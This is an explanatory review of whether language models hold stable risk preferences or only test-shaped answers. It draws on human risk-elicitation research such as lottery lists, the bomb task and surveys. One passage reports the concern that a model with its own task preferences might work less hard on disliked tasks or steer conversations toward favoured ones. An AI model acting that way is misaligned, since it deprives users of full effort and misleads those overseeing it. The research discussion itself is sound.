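# Do Language Models Have Stable Preferences, or Only Answers Shaped by the Test?

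## Preferences, elicitation and two ways to read a result

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists now measure the preferences of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They borrow most of their methods from research on people, including choices between gambles, questionnaires and pairs of outcomes to rank. They compute a score from the answers and report it as the model's attitude to risk, its values or its utilities. Researchers disagree about whether such a score describes the model or mostly the question that produced it. The same disagreement about people goes back to the 1960s.

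In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) gave models a choice between a guaranteed $30,000 and a 1% chance of $10 million. The gamble pays $100,000 on average, more than three times the sure sum. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the $30,000 and added that "expected value isn't the whole story for a one-shot decision". Economists call someone risk averse if they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Claude chose a sure sum far below the gamble's average payoff, so it seems to more than meet this definition.

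One reading is that Claude Opus 5 has a general tendency towards caution, which would also appear in other gambles, in a questionnaire about risk, or in how it managed someone's savings. The other reading is that the answer is an elicitation artifact, a product of this particular question that other tests of the same thing would not reproduce.

Two details of the wording might each have changed the answer. Fish and colleagues wrote the prompt as if it came from a user who had received the offer and wanted to know which option to pick. The model was therefore advising a stranger rather than saying what it wanted for itself, and many advisers are more careful with a stranger's money than with their own. The word "guaranteed" also appears in only one of the options. The researchers did swap the order of the options in half of the repetitions, so that any habit of naming the first one would average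 out.

### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Researchers who measure preferences want to combine these comparisons into an ordering of options that explains the agent's choices. This requires the comparisons to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.

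Calling the model "risk averse" based on its $30,000 answer assumes that its preferences are transitive. The definition compares the gamble with a sure $100,000, but the answer only shows that the model takes $30,000 over the gamble. It would presumably also take $100,000 over $30,000, and from these two preferences we infer that it would take $100,000 over the gamble. If the model's preferences are cyclic, that inference fails.

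A utility function puts numbers on an ordering, with a higher number for X than for Y exactly when the agent prefers X. The numbers represent the ordering and do not measure pleasure. If all one has is a ranking, any numbers in the right order will do. Gambles allow more, because they show how much an agent will risk for one outcome over another. In expected utility theory, which Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out, an agent values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, then taking the sure sum implies

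u($30,000) > 0.01 × u($10,000,000)

If we assume, for example, that the utility of winning x dollars is x to the power a, with a above zero, the inequality holds whenever a is below about 0.79. An a of 1 means choosing by average payoff alone, and lower values mean more risk aversion. This one answer therefore puts the model's a below about 0.79, and answers at other sure sums would narrow the range. This is roughly how a choice becomes a risk score. But the score depends on the assumed formula, and a researcher can fit the same formula to answers chosen by coin flips.

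### Elicitation tasks and procedural invariance

An elicitation task is a procedure that turns answers or choices into a measure of preference. The $30,000 question comes from one such task, a list of similar choices in which the guaranteed sum rises from one choice to the next. Questionnaires and games are also elicitation tasks. Logically the same question can take different forms in different tasks.

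Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, contrasted two ways of eliciting preferences. In choice, a person picks one of several options. In matching, the person fills in a missing value so that two options become equally attractive. In their matching example, a person states what chance of winning $750 is as attractive as a 10% chance of winning $2,500. Someone who answers "25%" should then choose a 30% chance of $750 over the 10% chance of $2,500. This expectation rests on procedural invariance, the assumption that logically equivalent tasks reveal the same preference. We make the same assumption when we weigh things. If a pan balance shows that one object is heavier than another, we expect a spring scale to show the same order.

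The same check would work on Claude Opus 5. A researcher could ask it what sure payment is exactly as good as the 1% chance of $10 million. An answer of $80,000 would contradict its choice of $30,000 over that chance.

It is less clear what such a contradiction would prove. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, point out that the preference might be unstable, or the two tasks might elicit different preferences. They add that a researcher could instead assume both stability and invariance, meaning that the preference does not change and both tasks measure it, and call the behaviour inconsistent. An experiment cannot test the two assumptions separately, because testing whether a preference is stable across methods requires assuming that the methods measure the same thing, and testing the methods requires assuming that the preference did not change.

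Judging choices inconsistent requires a theory of which preferences govern them. Economists usually use "risk preference" to mean an attitude to the spread of possible payoffs, while psychologists commonly use it to mean a propensity for activities that are rewarding but could end in loss or harm, as Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk Preference*. A chooser who takes the $30,000 and then goes white-water rafting is inconsistent only under a theory in which one attitude governs both choices.

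*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes two opposing views. Economists have traditionally assumed that preferences exist before anyone asks about them. A newer school holds that people construct preferences on the spot from the task and its context, and most researchers stand somewhere in between. If the newer school is right, better wording will not solve the problem, because there may be no truer preference to reveal. That possibility is at least as serious for language models as for human consumers.

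### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what an agent says it prefers or values when someone asks. A revealed preference is what its choices imply. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) define revealed preferences as tastes that rationalize an agent's observed actions, meaning an ordering under which the actions make sense. They warn that actions also contain mistakes. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock may do so only because she misunderstands the risk.

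Samuelson's proposal appeals to researchers who study machines because it lets them start measuring before anyone has settled whether a program has a mind. Philosophers who take preferences to be mental states can deny that machines have any and still accept that a machine may behave as if it were choosing from a ranked set of options. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, so on their view a machine could have preferences. On either view, whether a pattern of choices extends beyond one task is an empirical question.

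Economists, however, normally want choices to have consequences. In laboratory experiments with people, they often pick one of the participant's decisions at random and pay it out. Neither Claude Opus 5 nor the imagined user was going to receive $30,000. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves the term "revealed" for experiments in which the model has to carry out the task it picked, and excludes hypothetical choices, however vivid the scenario. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) is more permissive and counts a model's single-letter answer, A or B. "Choice" can thus mean different things in different studies, and in the $30,000 case it means a recommendation.

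### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It takes in a prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Buchanan and Foster write the formula as

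P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose that only "A" and "B" have any real chance of coming next, and that the score of "A" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "A" about 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and close to zero it is practically 100%, although the scores are the same throughout.

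Each answer is therefore one draw. To learn the probability behind it, a researcher can read the scores directly, if the developer has released the model's internals, or ask the question many times. Fish and colleagues repeated each of their $10 million questions 30 times per model. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, so a different draw early in the reasoning can change the final letter.

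Economists already use a formula of this form to model people's noisy choices, with utilities in place of token scores. Buchanan and Foster call the scores a utility index, but they treat conditions such as transitivity as things to test, because nothing in the architecture guarantees them. The shared formula therefore doesn't show that a language model has a utility function one can look up. It gives probabilities for any prompt, even if the $30,000 gets a different score when it moves from option A to option B.

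In the first stage of training, a language model learns to continue text of every kind, in any voice. Developers then train it further, for instance on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies. This post-training shapes a default character, usually a helpful assistant, which users get unless the prompt specifies another.

A prompt can change that character. If the same model is told to play a trader who loves long shots, it may well recommend the gamble. A measured preference therefore belongs to a model under a particular prompt, and even the neutral condition needs a prompt. Fish and colleagues told models to answer one of their questionnaires according to "your own personal preferences", but presented their gambles as requests for advice. The two sets of scores therefore differ in instructions as well as in task.

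### Three questions about stability

People who call a model's preferences "stable" or "consistent" may mean that its answers repeat, that the answers fit one ordering, or that this ordering holds in other tasks.

Repetition is the easiest test to run and the easiest to over-interpret. With the temperature near zero, a model will give the same answer to almost any question each time, and one that always outputs "A" is perfectly consistent even though its answers show no preference about money. Failure to repeat an answer doesn't rule out stable preferences either, because an agent that is nearly indifferent between two options should be expected to choose each of them some of the time.

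To fit one ordering, answers to different questions must be consistent with each other. The classic failure is a cycle. For example, a stamp collector might prefer stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. She then owns the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. Economists call this a money pump.

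An ordering can pass that test and still hold only in the task that produced it. A model might, for example, treat every gamble as an arithmetic exercise and name the option with the higher average payoff. Its answers would repeat and fit an ordering without cycles, but they might be no help in predicting what the model would advise someone thinking of quitting a job.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, describe something similar in people. A person starts from an arbitrary number, perhaps one from a social security card, and prices everything else sensibly in relation to it. The prices are so consistent that they create "an illusion of order", as if a settled preference had produced them. Fish and colleagues make the same distinction for models, asking separately whether an underlying theory captures a model's behaviour at all and whether an evaluation generalizes.

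### Why the answer matters

People who delegate decisions to a model cannot say in advance how they want every trade-off settled. Buchanan and Foster note that models already negotiate on people's behalf, synthesize the information behind lending decisions and advise households on saving. The model's own tendencies settle whatever the instructions don't cover, and when many such choices are made in one market, those tendencies affect how resources are allocated. A firm might choose the more cautious of two models based on a lottery score. If the score is an artifact of the test, the firm has learned nothing about how either model will handle a portfolio. If the chosen model's preferences also run in cycles, a trading partner could use the stamp dealer's trick, charging for each trade around the cycle, to take the firm's money.

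Audits of values have the same problem. Auditors give a model social-science surveys and report which culture its answers resemble. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) points out that these audits assume that cultural alignment is a property of the model rather than of the evaluation's design, and that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. An audit that doesn't test these assumptions could pass or fail a model because of how the questionnaire is laid out.

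Whether models have real preferences also matters to developers and philosophers. Wang and colleagues observe that a model with real preferences among tasks might work less hard on the ones it likes less or steer conversations towards the others, and that some philosophers would base claims about AI welfare on such preferences. A badly designed test could lead people to base those claims on an artifact, or to dismiss a real tendency that the test failed to detect.

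## How lottery lists, bomb tasks and surveys produce a risk score

Most tests of risk aversion record something simple, such as the row of a list where someone changes from one option to the other, or the number of boxes they decide to collect. These raw answers come in different units. To compare them, economists usually assume that the chooser maximizes expected utility with the power function

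u(x) = x^r

and look for the r that would have produced the answer. This is the formula from the $30,000 example, with r in place of a, so a lower r again means more risk aversion. Economists call a chooser who goes by average payoff alone (an r of 1) risk neutral, and one with a higher r risk seeking.

Marta is a hypothetical chooser whose r is 0.5, so her utility is the square root of the money she receives. Winning €400 is then only twice as good for her as winning €100 (a utility of 20 against 10). She is indifferent between a sure €100 and a coin toss for €400 or nothing, although the toss pays €200 on average. Marta never makes a mistake and her r never changes, so a good task should produce an estimate at or near 0.5.

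### Two kinds of lottery list

The best-known lottery list comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). In each of its ten rows, the chooser picks option A or option B. Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60. Option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10, so it is riskier. Only the chance of the higher prize changes from row to row, and within a row it is the same for both options.

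| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Risk-neutral choice | Marta's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | A | A |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | A | A |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | A | A |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | A | A |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | B | A |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | B | A |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | B | B |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | B | B |
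| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | B | B |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | B | B |

The experimenter pays out one row at random. Row 10 is a choice between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85, so it serves as a comprehension check.

To find Marta's switching point, let p be the chance of the higher prize and set the expected utilities of the two options equal:

p√2.00 + (1 − p)√1.60 = p√3.85 + (1 − p)√0.10

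1.265 + 0.149p = 0.316 + 1.646p

p ≈ 0.63

She prefers A while the chance is below 63%, so she makes six safe choices. A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent at about 45% and makes four.

A researcher who sees six safe choices can't infer that r is exactly 0.5, because any r between 0.32 and 0.59 produces the same answers. Holt and Laury give this range as 0.41 to 0.68 because they write the exponent as 1 − r, so that a higher number means more risk aversion. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which convention each study used.

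The second kind of list, from which the $30,000 question came, looks for a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is exactly as good as a given gamble. In a version from Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, the gamble is always a coin toss for €15 or €5, and the sure sum climbs in ten steps from €5 to €15. Marta's certainty equivalent is

(½√15 + ½√5)² ≈ €9.33

Marta therefore turns down €8.30 in row 4 and accepts €9.45 in row 5. A risk-neutral chooser values the toss at €10 and switches one row later, at €10.55. Because the steps are so wide, Marta's answers fit any r from slightly below zero to 0.59.

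For their smaller lotteries, Fish and colleagues calculated a score directly from the certainty equivalent instead of converting it to r. They subtracted the gamble's average payoff from the certainty equivalent and divided by the prize. Marta would value a 50% chance of $10 at $2.50, which is $2.50 below its average payoff, so her score would be −0.25. This method doesn't assume a utility function, but the score depends on the gamble. For a 25% chance of the same $10, hers would be about −0.19.

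### Tasks with a single decision

Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman reduced the measurement to one choice among five coin tosses. *A theoretical and experimental appraisal of four risk elicitation methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2015) uses a euro version in which the tosses pay €4 or €4, €6 or €3, €8 or €2, €10 or €1, and €12 or €0. The average payoff rises by 50 cents at each step, and so does the risk. Marta picks €8 or €2 because its expected utility of 2.12 is slightly higher than the 2.09 and 2.08 of the options on either side. A risk-neutral person picks €12 or €0.

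The investment game, which Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters introduced in 1997, presents the decision as a matter of managing money. Each participant receives €4 and decides how much of it to invest. The investment returns 2.5 times the stake with probability one half and is otherwise lost. Someone who invests m euros ends up with either 4 − m or 4 + 1.5m, so Marta maximizes

½√(4 − m) + ½√(4 + 1.5m)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4 + 1.5m = 2.25(4 − m), so m is €1.33, one third of her money. A risk-neutral chooser would invest all €4, because each euro invested adds 25 cents to the average payoff.

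*The “bomb” risk elicitation task* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) describes a test designed to need almost no arithmetic. The participant sees a square of 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb. In the standard version, the computer collects one box per second until she presses "Stop", and each box adds a fixed sum to her account. The experimenter draws the number of the box with the bomb only afterwards. If she collected that box, she loses everything.

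With k boxes, the chance of keeping the money is (100 − k)/100. If each box pays c, the expected utility is

((100 − k)/100) × (ck)^r

This is highest where r(100 − k) = k, which rearranges to

k = 100r/(1 + r)

The payment per box cancels out of the formula. For Marta the formula gives 33.3, so she stops at 33 because she can only collect whole boxes. A risk-neutral chooser stops at 50. To turn an observed answer into a score, a researcher reverses the formula, r = k/(100 − k).

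### Risk surveys

Survey researchers ask people about risk directly. In a long-running German household study, respondents answer a single question, on a scale from 0 to 10, about whether they are generally prepared to take risks or try to avoid them. DOSPERT, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Scale, has 30 items about ethics, money, health and safety, social life and recreation. They include moving to a city far from one's extended family and disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue. Fish and colleagues used a version with a seven-point scale and averaged the answers.

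No formula connects this average to r. Marta's square-root utility describes how she values money, but it doesn't determine whether she would move away from her parents. The items also don't state the odds or the stakes, so respondents have to imagine them. Someone might give the move a low rating because it seems risky, or because she likes where she lives. The lotteries make the stakes clear, but they cover only money. An average can also hide large differences between areas of life, since a person who speaks her mind to everyone and never gambles may get the same score as someone moderate in everything.

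### Coarse intervals and extreme scores

The single-choice tasks differ greatly in how finely they sort people. Marta's pick among the five coin tosses fits any r from about 0.33 to 0.62. The riskiest toss, €12 or €0, fits any r above about 0.80, so mildly risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking people all fall into one category. The investment game has a similar ceiling, because nobody can invest more than the full €4. Crosetto and Filippin estimate that about a fifth of their participants had an r of 1 or more, so these ceilings affect a sizeable minority.

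Even below the ceiling, equal changes in the answers do not produce equal changes in r. Raising the investment from 50% to 90% of the money raises r only from 0.68 to 0.87, while going from 50 boxes to 90 in the bomb task raises it from 1 to 9. One reckless or confused participant can therefore shift a group's average r a long way in the bomb task, but would barely change it in the investment game, even by investing everything.

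The power function also implies that multiplying every prize by the same number shouldn't change a person's choices. If every prize in the Holt and Laury list is 20 times larger, both sides of Marta's equation grow by the same factor and she still switches at 63%. Holt and Laury tested this with real money. Participants made 5.2 safe choices on average at the original prizes and 6.0 when the prizes were 20 times larger. A group of 18 people who faced prizes 90 times larger averaged 7.2. When the larger prizes were only hypothetical, the averages stayed close to 5. So one value of r describes a person only at stakes close to those in the test, and hypothetical prizes can hide how choices change as real stakes rise.

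### Choices inside a list

Someone who fills in a lottery list sees all its rows at once, and economists have long suspected that people tend to switch in the middle. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre tested the effect of the surrounding rows by removing some of them. With the full Holt and Laury list, 71% of participants chose the safe option in row 6 and 34% in row 7. Without the last three rows, where the prizes are most likely, these shares fell to 58% and 18%. People looked less risk averse even though the decisions in rows 6 and 7 were unchanged.

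A pull towards the middle doesn't explain this well, because it would also predict a clear rise in safe choices when the first three rows are removed. That rise was small (to 76% and 36%) and not statistically significant. The position of the deleted rows wasn't responsible either, because the effect remained when the researchers printed the list upside down. They found no significant effect of the same kind in the certainty-equivalent list and could not say why the two lists differed.

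Placing a choice in a list can change it too. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. Their explanation is that paying for one random row makes the whole list a large gamble, and people who don't follow expected utility theory may respond to that gamble instead of treating each row separately. Fish and colleagues showed human participants a full list but gave models each row as a separate question. The models therefore could not see where the middle of the list was, and the two groups took slightly different tests.

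People can also answer a list in ways that no value of r explains. A person might choose A, then B, then A again, even though B becomes steadily more attractive further down the list. In Holt and Laury's first round, 28 of 212 participants switched back at least once. Crosetto and Filippin cite a pooled sample of 6,315 people from 54 papers, in which 17% answered inconsistently.

Researchers deal with inconsistent answers in different ways. Holt and Laury counted the safe choices regardless of order. Crosetto and Filippin excluded inconsistent participants, 20 of the 88 in their experiment. Holzmeister and Stefan allowed only one switching point, which gives every participant a usable score but removes the evidence that some were confused.

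Counting safe choices is the most likely of these methods to mislead if some choosers have no preference. A person who flips a coin in every row makes five safe choices on average, which Holt and Laury classify as "slightly risk averse". Someone who stops at random in the bomb task collects 50 boxes on average, the same number as a risk-neutral person. Someone who invests a random amount in the investment game invests half the money on average, which is equivalent to an r of 0.68. A chooser with no preference would therefore look mildly risk averse in the list and the investment game, but risk neutral in the bomb task.

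### Bombs and sure options

The delayed draw in the bomb task solves a problem with an older test, the balloon task, in which each pump of air earns money until the participant stops or the balloon bursts. A burst ends the turn, so the researcher never learns how many pumps that person would have chosen. This happens most often with the boldest participants. Crosetto and Filippin call such data truncated, but the usual statistical term is censored, because the researcher still knows that the person wanted at least as many pumps as they made.

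Crosetto and Filippin measured the effect with a version of the bomb task in which the bomb, in box 62, went off as soon as the participant reached it. About 20% of the 122 participants were still collecting at that point, so the researchers learned only that these people wanted more than 61 boxes. The average did not differ significantly from that in the standard version, so delaying the explosion does not seem to have made people bolder.

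They also tried to turn the game into one about losses. They put €2.50 on each participant's desk, told her that she would lose it by starting, and described collecting the first 25 boxes as winning it back. People collected 46.3 boxes on average, against 46.5 in the standard version, although they rated the loss version as more complicated. In a static version, where participants name a number, the average was about 44. Neither difference was significant, but more of the answers in the static version made no sense.

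This is good evidence that the average changes little with how the task is presented, at least among the mostly student participants in Jena, but weaker evidence that the task measures an attitude to risk. In the standard version, almost 15% of participants stopped at exactly 50, which gives a score of 1. A risk-neutral person would stop there, but so would someone who picks the middle of the board, or who treats the game as a puzzle and works out which number earns the most on average.

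A participant can avoid all risk in the investment game by keeping her €4, and in the five coin tosses by picking the one that pays €4 either way. The sure sum may become a reference point, so that any lower payoff feels like a loss. The bomb task guarantees no positive sum, and the Holt and Laury list guarantees only $1.60, through option A.

This difference could help explain why men take more risk than women in some tasks but not in others. In Crosetto and Filippin's comparison of four tasks, men invested 73% of their money and women 56%, and men also picked riskier coin tosses. In the bomb task and the Holt and Laury list, men and women hardly differed. When the same researchers added a sure option to the bomb task and the list in follow-up experiments, gender differences appeared. But the difference in the coin tosses remained after they removed the sure option, so it can't be the whole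 explanation.

### Utility or probability?

Converting answers to r assumes that people take probabilities at face value. Many theories of choice allow for probability weighting, in which a person treats a 60% chance, say, as if it were smaller. Suppose that someone values money in direct proportion to its amount, so that her r is 1, but gives a 60% chance a weight of only 0.44 and a 70% chance a weight of 0.50. In the Holt and Laury list, she prefers A as long as the weight on the higher prize is below about 0.45, so she makes six safe choices, like Marta. The standard conversion would give her an r of around 0.45, which would imply that she is averse to risk because of how she values money, when her caution comes entirely from how she treats probabilities.

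Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) argue in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?* that this problem affects lottery lists in general, because a single list is unlikely to contain enough information to separate the two causes. Using lists of different designs helps, and they found that combining information from different lists improved predictions. For example, when the probability stays at 50% and only the money changes, one unknown weight applies to every row, so the answers give more information about the value of money.

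### A simulation with known preferences

Nobody knows a human participant's true r, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between tasks comes from the tasks themselves. To avoid this problem, Crosetto and Filippin simulated 100,000 choosers and set their preferences. Each chooser had a power utility function, with r drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The simulated choosers completed the Holt and Laury list, the five coin tosses, the investment game and the bomb task, unaffected by framing, boredom or reference points. The researchers then converted the answers back to r using the correct formula.

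They ran the simulation first with perfect choosers like Marta, then with random noise added to each chooser's r, and also with 10% of the choosers picking answers at random. The table gives the average r from each task. The true average was 0.80 in every run.

| Task | Perfect choosers | Noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 | No noise, 10% answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury list | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
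| Five coin tosses | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Investment game | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Bomb task | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.12 |

Even perfect choosers looked too cautious in the coin tosses and the investment game, because scores there are capped at 1. Noise made this worse, since a random cautious choice could lower a score a lot but a bold one could not raise it past the cap. In the bomb task, noise made choosers look too bold, because a random choice of 90 boxes gives an r of 9 and a random choice of 10 gives 0.11. Medians were distorted much less than averages, staying between 0.71 and 0.82 in every condition, and Crosetto and Filippin recommend them for comparing tasks.

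The simulation that put the Holt and Laury list clearly ahead was biased in its favour. Crosetto and Filippin did not let any virtual chooser, even those answering at random, switch back and forth or reject the larger sure prize in row 10, though real participants do both.

The simulation shows that tasks can disagree about people with identical preferences, but it does not account for all the disagreement in real data. When Crosetto and Filippin gave 350 people in Jena one task each, the median r was 0.07 for the coin tosses, 0.45 for the Holt and Laury list, 0.66 for the bomb task and 0.75 for the investment game, even though the four groups had rated their own willingness to take risks almost identically. Nearly 14% of the coin-toss group took the sure €4, which requires an r below −1 under the power formula. None of the 100,000 virtual choosers did so in the simulation without random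 answering. Crosetto and Filippin concluded that the tasks probably elicit different preferences, as well as measuring the same preference with different errors.

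## Whether people show the same risk preference across tasks

Crosetto and Filippin gave each participant only one task, so they could compare groups but not the same person across tasks. The most cautious people in one task might still be the most cautious in another. If so, a risk score would be useful for comparing people even if its level were wrong.

Researchers test this by giving the same people several tasks and correlating their scores. A correlation near 1 means that two tasks rank people in nearly the same order, and a correlation of 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. Psychologists call agreement between tasks meant to measure the same thing convergent validity. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation. The human results also matter for judging language models, because it would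 be odd to require more agreement from a model than people show before granting that it has a preference.

### The same people in several tasks

Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck the bomb task, the Holt and Laury list, a certainty-equivalent list and a choice among six coin tosses. They scaled the prizes so that a risk-neutral person would expect about €12 from each task, and paid out one task at random. The rank correlations between tasks ran from 0.22 to 0.37, all significantly above zero.

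The group also appeared more cautious in some tasks than in others. The best-fitting r was 0.16 in the certainty-equivalent list, 0.37 in the bomb task, 0.40 in the Holt and Laury list and 0.61 in the coin tosses.

A correlation does not measure such differences in level. Suppose half of a group collects 60 boxes and picks the third coin toss, while the other half collects 70 boxes and picks the fourth. The correlation is 1, yet everyone is risk seeking in the bomb task and risk averse in the coin tosses. People whose r never changes can also produce a low correlation if the tasks divide the scale differently, because each answer fits a range of r.

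For this reason, Holzmeister and Stefan also checked, for each student and each of the six pairs of tasks, whether a single value of r could explain both answers. Someone like Marta would score 6 out of 6. The students averaged 2.8, and simulated choosers who answered at random averaged 1.3. When the researchers simulated people whose answers followed the real distribution in each task but were unrelated across tasks, the results looked much like the students' own. Knowing a student's answer in one task therefore helped little in predicting their answer in another, though the positive correlations show that it helped somewhat.

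Older and less educated participants don't seem to be more consistent across tasks than students. Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022), in *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, surveyed 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers, with an average age of 59. Members picked one of four pensions, each with a possible good and bad outcome, made five choices between a riskier and a safer pension, and divided €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. The two pension tasks had a rank correlation of 0.46. The payment task had a correlation of 0.01 with each of them.

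That last figure probably reflects the payment task more than the members. Both payments were certain, so the task contained no risk. Economists can still calculate r from it, because the curved utility function that makes a person avoid gambles should also make her spread money evenly over time. But a person may dislike gambling and still be happy to receive all her money in a single year. In that case the two kinds of task measure different things, even though economists call both results r.

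### Questionnaires and behavioural tasks

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, compared 39 measures of risk taking in 1,507 adults. One type of measure asked people how willing they were to take risks, another asked how often they did risky things such as drinking or gambling, and the third consisted of behavioural tasks like those in the previous section. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports that the average correlations were 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same type and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different types.

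Even so, the researchers found what they call a general factor of risk preference. A factor is a score that a statistical model calculates to account for correlations among many measures. General intelligence is a well-known example. In the researchers' model, each answer is a mixture of the general factor, one of seven specific factors (for health, traffic or choices among lotteries, for example) and a remainder. The University of Basel, where several of the researchers worked, reports that the general factor accounts for 61% of the explained variance. Explained variance excludes the remainder, so the general factor accounts for less than 61% of all the differences between people's answers.

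The general factor also came mostly from what people said about themselves. Frey and colleagues write that it emerged from stated preferences and extended to reports of concrete risky activities, while self-ratings were only weakly linked to behavioural tasks. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that the factor was stable over six months, with a retest reliability of 0.85 in a subset of 109 participants, and that behavioural measures were less reliable. The comparison slightly favours the factor, because its score combines answers to many questions, which averages out some of the noise in each.

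In a second paper on the same participants, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues examined six behavioural tasks and called the disagreement between their results the "risk elicitation puzzle". Holzmeister and Stefan report that substantial differences remained after Pedroni's team controlled for measurement error and skill with numbers. People's choices across tasks also did not consistently fit expected utility theory or its best-known rival, prospect theory, which allows for probability weighting and a special dislike of losses.

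The largest body of evidence comes from surveys in which the same people answer the same questions year after year. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 such surveys, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of variation in its scores that is not random noise. A simple retest correlation mixes noise with real change, since people become more or less cautious over the years. The researchers separated the two by modelling how retest correlations fall as the interval between tests grows. Noise lowers the correlation even when the second test follows almost at once, whereas real change accumulates over time.

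The estimated average reliability was 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reports of risky activities and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Reliability varied most among the reports, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. Measures with several items were more reliable than those with one. Most tasks consisted of several choices and most self-ratings of a single question, so the low reliability of the tasks looks even worse.

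The average correlation was 0.17 between any two measures, 0.41 between two self-ratings, 0.20 between two behavioural tasks, and around 0.1 or less between measures of different types. The self-ratings agreed more closely than the tasks even though they covered many more areas of life, while the tasks were nearly all about money. Part of this advantage may have nothing to do with risk, because a person who thinks of herself as daring can describe herself that way when asked about her career, her health and her savings, year after year, whatever she does.

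### Pricing a gamble and choosing it

The clearest failures of procedural invariance come from asking people two questions about the same gambles. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between bets and also to put a price on each one. For example, one bet might offer an 80% chance of $4 and the other a 20% chance of $16, so that both pay $3.20 on average. Many people choose the likelier bet but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

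A common explanation is that people give more weight to whichever feature of a bet resembles the answer they have to give. A price is a sum of money, so someone naming a price thinks mainly about the size of the prize, while someone choosing between bets thinks more about the chance of winning. If people were only being careless, they should choose the long shot and put the higher price on the likely bet about as often as they do the reverse, but that is much rarer.

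William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund found in 2010 that people's risk attitudes can differ depending on whether they price a gamble or choose between it and a sure sum. When participants priced gambles, they were risk seeking about unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse about likely gains and unlikely losses, as prospect theory predicts. When they instead chose between each gamble and a sure sum equal to its average payoff, this pattern disappeared, and the researchers could not distinguish individual decisions from random choice. The difference between methods appeared within the same person and remained when participants could review and change their decisions.

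A person's measured risk preference can differ even between two ways of asking for a price. Holt and Laury note that a high selling price for a lottery implies risk seeking, and a low buying price implies risk aversion. People tend to ask for more when they sell something than they would pay to buy it, so the same person can appear to have both preferences. Holt and Laury used choices in their list to avoid this problem.

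R. Mark Isaac and Duncan James measured people's risk preferences from their bids in an auction and from the prices they put on a gamble when a random draw decided whether they traded. The correlation between the two scores was −0.33, so people who looked more cautious in one task tended to look bolder in the other. This was the lowest of roughly 90 correlations that Holzmeister and Stefan collected from the literature. The highest was 0.86, so a researcher could support almost any conclusion about stability by choosing the right pair of tasks.

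### Two tasks that agreed

*Eliciting risk preferences* found more consistent behavior in a large field experiment, in which over 2,000 people played the investment game and also picked from an ordered set of coin tosses. Their attitudes to risk were "fairly stable" across the two tasks. A person's consistency depended on gender, skill with numbers, the father's education and personality.

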